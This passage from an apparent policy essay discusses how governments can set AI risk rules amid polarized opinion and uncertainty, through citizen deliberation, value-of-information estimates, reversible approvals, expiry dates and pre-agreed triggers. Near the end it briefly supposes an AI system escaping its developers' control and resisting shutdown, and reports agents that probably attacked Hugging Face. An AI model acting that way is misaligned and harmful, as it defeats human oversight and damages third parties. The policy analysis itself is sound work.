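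Whether AI fits Sunstein's account or Kahan's matters because information can correct a blunder more easily than a belief tied to someone's identity. Christiansen and Hallsson cite a 2016 survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans accepted that humans were causing global warming. The party gap on AI was much smaller in Pew's 2026 survey, at seven points. In 2023, Republicans had been the more concerned party. The comparison with global warming is rough, since the questions and groups differ, but it suggests that beliefs about AI are not yet firmly tied to party. That could change, since global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s either. Similarly, the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, became a cultural issue only after missteps by its manufacturer.

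Christiansen and Hallsson conclude that governments face a dilemma. If they follow public opinion, they will act on false beliefs, but if they ignore it, they will neglect people's values. Ideally, governments would do what citizens would want if they knew the facts. Nobody can observe this directly, but a government can let a group of citizens learn the facts, discuss them, and say what they want. *Experts, Economists, Democrats* likewise urges a democratic alternative to ranking risks by expert judgement or by willingness to pay.

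There is some evidence that discussion between opponents brings their factual beliefs closer together. People are also more likely to accept a fact if doing so doesn't threaten their values. In one study, supporters of free markets and established authority rated the risk of climate change higher after reading that geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming, was needed to deal with it. Such people might take AI risk more seriously if they first heard about private auditors and insurance instead of a new government agency.

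This technique can also produce agreements that have no practical effect. French law once allowed abortion in an "emergency", which won over some conservatives. But the law did not define an emergency, and no one could question a woman's declaration that one existed. An AI law that required "human oversight" without defining it could similarly win everyone's support without changing anything in practice.

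Deliberation can't supply facts that nobody has. If the experts who brief a citizens' panel underestimate a risk fourfold, its members may learn to do the same. The panel is better suited to questions of value, such as how much extra to pay to avoid a catastrophe, or whether a company should need people's consent before exposing them to a risk. It can add little to an estimate of how often a particular safeguard fails.

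Some checks on public panics leave the decision with whoever already makes it. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein discuss congressional oversight of risk, peer review and a public website with information about risks. These would give people who privately doubt a scare something to cite. They could also help spread a warning that experts have ignored, provided the reviewers don't all come from the group that ignored it.

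### What to do when the direction of error is unknown

For many AI risks, a government can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low, but it still has to choose a budget. Suppose its middle estimate of a harm is $100 million, but the true figure is equally likely to be $25 million or $400 million, an average of $212.5 million. In the spending model with k = 0.1, the government should spend $30.6 million, about $7.5 million more than if it were sure of the middle estimate. Uncertainty is a reason to spend more here because underestimating the harm costs more than overestimating it. But where precaution sacrifices large benefits, uncertainty can be a reason for lighter rules.

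If the government learned the true figure before setting its budget, it would spend either $9.2 million or $36.9 million, and the expected total cost would fall by $7.5 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $7.5 million for research that settled the question. A study with a one in ten chance of settling it would be worth up to $750,000. If the possible figures were closer together, at $80 million and $125 million, settling the question would be worth about $250,000.

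Research money does the most good where people disagree widely and a study could plausibly settle the question. People disagree very widely about the chance of extinction by 2100, but no study will settle it soon. Researchers can more easily find out whether political deepfakes change votes, or whether a new model helps beginners in a laboratory, because they can run randomised trials.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that researchers study a harm's causes when two groups disagree about how likely it is, and the chain of events that would follow when they disagree about its impact. In their survey, voters and experts disagreed more about impact, so on this advice more work should go into what an AI failure would do to a hospital or a power grid. They also recommend balancing effort across all classes of AI risk to ease both groups' concerns. That may be politically wise, but it could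 mean putting too much effort into small risks, because easing concern is a different aim from preventing the most harm.

Rules that a government can undo also limit the damage from a mistake. If an AI system has an even chance of bringing $10 million a year in benefits or doing $30 million a year in damage, permanent approval loses an expected $100 million over ten years, and a permanent ban gains nothing. The government could instead approve the system for one year, learn whether it is harmful, and withdraw approval if it is. The first year has an expected loss of $10 million, but the next nine have a 50% chance of bringing $90 million in benefits, so the expected gain is $35 million.

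This works only if the government can withdraw the system. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so it is better to test first. If a year of laboratory tests would reveal the same information as a release, the expected gain is $45 million, because the government avoids the risky first year. But laboratory tests may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, so a limited release that the company can end may reveal more.

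An expiry date can stop a mistaken rule from staying in force after the scare that produced it has passed. But it can also end a good rule while it is still needed, because a safeguard that works leaves few accidents to justify renewing it. Before letting a rule expire, the government should therefore consider what would probably happen without it, and could relax it in one place first to find out.

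Finally, governments can decide in advance what evidence would make them change a rule. People who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree on what would count as a warning sign. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and resisted a shutdown, the sceptic described earlier would still be far less worried than her opponents, but both sides could agree now that such an escape should lead to compulsory outside audits.

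A trigger of this kind needs a clear definition and someone other than the developer to check whether it has occurred. It must also come early enough to leave time to act. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a trigger that depends on a company noticing such an attack would not help against a disaster that unfolds in two days. For extinction, the trigger has to be a capability or a near miss, because recorded harm would come too late.

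Promises to act on a trigger can fail too. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards when it became concerned about competitors. A law is harder to abandon, and an agreement between several companies would weaken the excuse that a rival might get ahead. Triggers should also loosen rules. Some restrictions should end automatically if a worrying ability fails to appear in a fixed number of well-designed tests. Otherwise, sceptics will have little reason to accept those restrictions.
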